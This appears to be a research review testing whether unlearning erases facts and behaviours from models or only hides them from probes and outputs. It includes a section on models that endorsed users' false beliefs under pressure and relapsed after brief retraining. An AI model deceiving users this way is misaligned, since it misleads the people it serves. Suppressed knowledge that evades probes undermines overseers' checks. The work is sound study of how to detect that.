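The linear probe predicts a person's city from the activation at the last token, and Kaleem tested it only on people whose prompts were not in its training data. The probe can work on these people because a model that has learned the facts encodes "Paris" in a similar way for everyone born there. In a model that never learned them, nothing links an invented name to a city, so the probe can do no better than chance.

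The logit lens diagnostic applies the model's output step to a middle layer's activation to see how probable the correct city already is at that layer. Relearning gain measures how much accuracy improves on half of the forgotten people after the model trains on the other half, compared with the same procedure on people it was never taught. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing models in which the knowledge is suppressed from one in which it is absent.

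| Diagnostic | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the training questions | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to reworded questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

On most of these measures, absent models from different training runs scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against each other. A model's answers are therefore almost no help in determining whether it is hiding the facts, whereas the probe can usually detect this.

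Some of this success follows from the design. A suppressed model has the same activations as the present model in the fixed layers, so a diagnostic that uses them must give the same result for both. The last-layer probe is a fairer test because the changed layers could have destroyed the information, though they mostly did not.

### Unlearned models that look clean to a probe

Kaleem then applied the diagnostics to ordinary unlearning methods, whose true result is unknown. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the relevant activations towards a random direction. The AUROCs below again use the absent model as the comparison.

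| Unlearned model | Linear probe | Relearning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, NPO | 0.54–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 0.50–0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.69 |

Kaleem concludes that probe results suggest the facts are gone from all these models, but relearning shows they are not. The RMU result supports this well. After RMU, the probe's accuracy in identifying the right city was 10%, the same as on the absent model, yet the facts came back even faster than in the present model.

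The evidence on NPO is weaker. With 48 people per model, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, and on Qwen3 the two diagnostics gave overlapping AUROCs. The diagnostics differ much more on a second scale, where 0 is the absent model's average and 1 is the present model's. On that scale, the NPO models scored 0.01 to 0.11 on the probe three quarters of the way through the model and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. But Kaleem warns that the relearning scale is unstable when the present and absent models barely differ. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one absent model, so the test's normal variation is unknown.

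Probing and relearning can give different results because a probe reads only activations, while relearning also depends on the weights. The weights may still be close to a setting that produces the facts even when the activations no longer encode them linearly.

One test flagged every unlearned model by checking whether the correct answer was abnormally unlikely, which requires no access to activations. A model that was never taught someone's birthplace should not rank the true city below the others. On Qwen3, the absent model gave the correct answer an average log-probability of −11.4. The RMU model's average was 8 units lower, which makes the answer about 3,000 times less likely, and the NPO models' averages were 23 to 46 units lower. Part of the drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probabilities of answers about people no model had been taught, but those for the forgotten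 people fell further. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a similar gap of 2.82 units in a different set of models.

This shows that unlearning lowered the answers' probability too far, but it doesn't show that the facts remain in the model. An edit could in principle erase a fact completely and also make its answer abnormally unlikely. None of Kaleem's reference models fits this description, so the study doesn't measure the test's false positive rate.

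Tests on models whose true state is known can also expose a bad rule. An earlier version of Kaleem's study counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for the forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for people the model was never taught about. On GPT-2, LEACE failed this test at every layer although it had removed all linear information about the cities, while a suppressed Qwen3 model passed. The distance activations move is therefore a poor measure of what information they still carry.

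Testing on models whose true state is known also reveals software errors. A mistake in how Kaleem's earlier code padded prompts made a GPT-2 model that knew all the facts marked for forgetting appear to know only 38% of them.

These results come from very small models and one-word facts. NPO reached the comparison point on all three Qwen3 runs only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on general damage.

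### When the absent model also passes the probe

Invented birthplaces suit this kind of test because, unlike most properties, they can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied image classifiers made to forget an entire class of photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as airplanes, a method called UNSIR reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.48%. A linear probe trained on the same network's last-layer features still identified that class 85.29% of the time.

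Comparing the network with one that Gao and colleagues retrained from scratch without the class shows that the gap does not prove the first network forgot nothing.

| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 74.40% | 75.00% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00% | 77.35% | 0.00% | 85.20% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 3.80% | 73.60% |
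| Random labels | 0.00% | 92.49% | 0.00% | 79.00% |
| SVD | 0.00% | 61.80% | 0.00% | 67.00% |

*Accuracy on the one forgotten class.*

A network that had never seen the class gave a probe accuracy of 77.35%, so only about 8 points of UNSIR's score could be a remnant of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network gave a higher probe accuracy than both UNSIR and the original network. Gao and colleagues explain that features learned for other classes transfer to the missing one. The probe trains on images from every class, including the forgotten one, so it can learn to recognise airplanes from shapes and textures that the network learned from birds and ships.

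They nevertheless treat a lower probe score as better forgetting and propose methods to reduce it. The lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 31.16%, far below the retrained network's. If the aim is to match a network that never saw the class, that result overshoots, much as the unlearned language models did on log-probability.

Gao and colleagues also applied random-label training to only the final classification layer, which left the original network's features unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to 0.00%, with 93.39% on the other classes. The result is a suppressed model in Kaleem's sense, and no measure of its answers would distinguish it from the retrained network.

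A probe can also score well on a model that never learned what the probe is meant to detect. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish memorised passages from close paraphrases, and tested them on new passages. To correct for wording, they subtracted a probe's accuracy at telling two unmemorised paraphrases apart. The remaining advantage averaged 0.323 in Pythia-70M and 0.188 in the same network with random weights, which can't have memorised anything. More than half of the apparent memory signal can therefore arise without memorisation. In a separate test on a small model that had learned to recite one sentence, the probe still scored 1.000 after each of five unlearning methods, but a perfect score can't show whether the memory was partly lost.

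### How an output can vanish while its feature remains

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features from those numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant called the bias, and the network replaces any negative result with zero.

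Suppose a feature B raises its own output score from 0.1 to 0.6, and training to silence B then lowers the bias by 1. The scores become −0.9 without B and −0.4 with it. They still differ by 0.5, but the network outputs 0 in both cases because both scores are below the threshold for a nonzero output.

This is roughly what happened when Samanta and colleagues held the compressing layer fixed and trained the network to stop reporting B. In 30 networks, the output's average AUROC for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Resetting the single bias to its old value raised the average to 0.820. Recovery was incomplete. In a set of 100 networks, the restored output caught only 35.5% of inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

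Another repair turned negative scores positive. This made the output active again, but its AUROC was only 0.159 because it now responded more strongly when B was absent. A test that only checked whether the output had increased would have counted this as recovery. For the same reason, experiments that restore refusal need to include harmless prompts.

When the compressing layer could change too, restoring the bias no longer worked. After suppression, a linear probe's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but the score of a nonlinear probe built from decision trees fell only from 0.931 to 0.722. Information about B had survived in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect. That information was fragile, since adding a little noise to the four numbers lowered the nonlinear probe's score to 0.502.

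Samanta and colleagues traced the weakening to training on the *other* 15 outputs. Training on those alone, with no penalty on B's own output, shrank B's contribution to about one eightieth of its original size. B shares the four numbers with the other features and disturbs their reconstruction, so shrinking B reduces the error on them. Ordinary further training might similarly weaken an unused refusal signal in a language model that no longer refuses, but Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large models behave the same way.

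### Unlearning a behaviour

Refusal is a behaviour that depends on conditions, so unlearned behaviour is a closer parallel than unlearned facts. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) edited two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Before the edit, both models answered factual questions correctly when asked neutrally, but often endorsed a user's false belief if the system prompt told them to agree with the user. The edit trained each model to give its neutral answer even under that instruction. Deception on new questions fell from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on the DeepSeek model.

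Tang and Khanna then trained new probes at eight layers to distinguish prompts with the pressure from neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.99 before the edit and 0.93 to 0.99 after it. But the pressure is written into the prompt, so a text-only classifier should also separate them easily. A high score means that the model still processes the instruction, which is about as informative as a harm probe's success on a model that no longer refuses.

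Tang and Khanna also measured where the activations for pressured prompts lay along the original model's direction from neutral to pressured. At layer 8, the edit hardly changed that direction. At layer 56, the edit moved the average position from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on the DeepSeek model. They interpret this as a late counter-shift, in which the model still detects the pressure but the edit cancels its effect near the output.

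That reading is plausible, but the figures cover only pressured prompts. If the activations for neutral prompts moved just as far, the whole set shifted and the old direction still ranks the prompts correctly, but if they stayed where they were, the order reversed. The averages for neutral prompts would show which happened. Testing whether the shift causes the honest answers would require an intervention.

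A reversal would mislead anyone who relied on a carried-over probe's accuracy. Rupa and Andy found a related problem in some of their edited models, where probes got nearly every label wrong. Accuracy fell towards 0 instead of 0.5, although the two classes remained separable. They recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy. That statistic exceeds 0.5 even for a useless probe, so its baseline has to come from shuffled labels. In their main test, which took the best of five layers, 5% of shuffled runs reached 0.929 or more.

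To test whether the *decision* to deceive survived, Tang and Khanna needed a probe that predicted which questions the original model would answer deceptively. Its AUROC was at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on the DeepSeek model, so they did not use it on the edited models. They say they can't determine from these activations whether any precursor of the behaviour remains. They were right to check the probe on the original models first, because if a probe barely detects a decision in a model that certainly makes it, its failure on an edited model is not evidence that the decision is gone.

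The behaviour itself returned easily. After ten further training steps on deceptive examples, QwQ gave answers flagged as deceptive 65.2% of the time, up from 1.1%, and the DeepSeek model did so 82.5% of the time, up from 4.9%. The same examples made the original models deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. But these were questions where the models had already resisted the pressure, so they may have been harder to corrupt. A fairer comparison would use a model that had never learned the behaviour, which Tang and Khanna did not have. Their scores for forgetting instead use the original model's neutral answers as the target, which defines the edited model's intended answers but not its intended activations.

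### Three reference models for refusal

Kaleem's design can be applied to refusal, but a probe would score above chance even on the model without refusal. The nearest existing reference is a base model, on which harm probes score 0.907 to 0.944. Refusal is similar in this way to Gao and colleagues' image classes, which a network could represent without having trained on them. A base model has also had no chat training, so it differs from a chat model in far more than refusal.

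Released chat models have another drawback as references. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out that developers don't disclose the data that taught these models to refuse, and that the models' behaviour varies greatly. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The paper therefore trains its own models from base models.

A refusal study would need these three references, all made from one base model:

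- **Present:** a model with general chat training and refusal training.
- **Absent:** a model with the same chat training, in the same order, without the refusal examples. Several training runs would show how much a diagnostic varies by chance.
- **Suppressed:** a model that refuses as rarely as the absent one, although its activations up to some layer are identical to the present model's.

The absent model is the hardest to build correctly. Replacing the refusals in its training data with harmful answers would train it to comply, which is different from never having learned to refuse. Dropping those examples avoids this problem but leaves fewer harmful requests in the training data. The base model's pretraining data may also contain many refusals, so researchers would have to measure the absent model's refusal rate instead of assuming it is zero.

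For the suppressed model, the unchanged layers must include the point where the information needed for refusal has formed. Otherwise the model might preserve only its recognition of harm. The copying experiments by Lee, Lee and colleagues offer a way to find that point. On Llama-3.1-8B, copying the original model's state at layer 18 was enough to restore refusal almost completely.

A harm probe and a valid probe for the refusal decision should give different results on these models:

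| Reference | Refuses harmful requests | Harm probe | Valid refusal-decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Usually | High | High |
| Absent | Rarely | High | No better than the prompt's content allows |
| Suppressed | Rarely | High | High in the unchanged layers |

The decision probe would be trained on harmful requests that the present model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, with labels taken from that model's responses. Some refusals will be predictable from the request alone, for example if the model refuses the more serious ones. A second probe, trained on the absent model with the same labels, would measure how predictable they are. If it did as well as the first, the decision probe would be detecting the severity or topic of the request rather than the model's decision. With 200 requests per class, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, half the standard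 error with Kaleem's 48 people.

Researchers have built parts of this set, but none of the studies described here has all three models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides a controlled present reference by training models from three families to refuse under a single protocol. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models that differ only in the type of safety training. Neither is an absent reference, because both received safety training, but the pair shows that a developer can hold everything else constant. Lee, Lee and colleagues came close to a suppressed reference when they held layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and refusal still fell to 1% or less.

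Even a full set of reference models would cover only the kind of suppression used in its suppressed model. In Kaleem's suppressed models, the lower layers kept the facts in their original form, and probes found them. RMU changed the activations themselves, and the same probes found nothing, although the model relearned quickly. A refusal study would therefore need more than one kind of suppressed reference model before a low probe score could count as evidence of removal.
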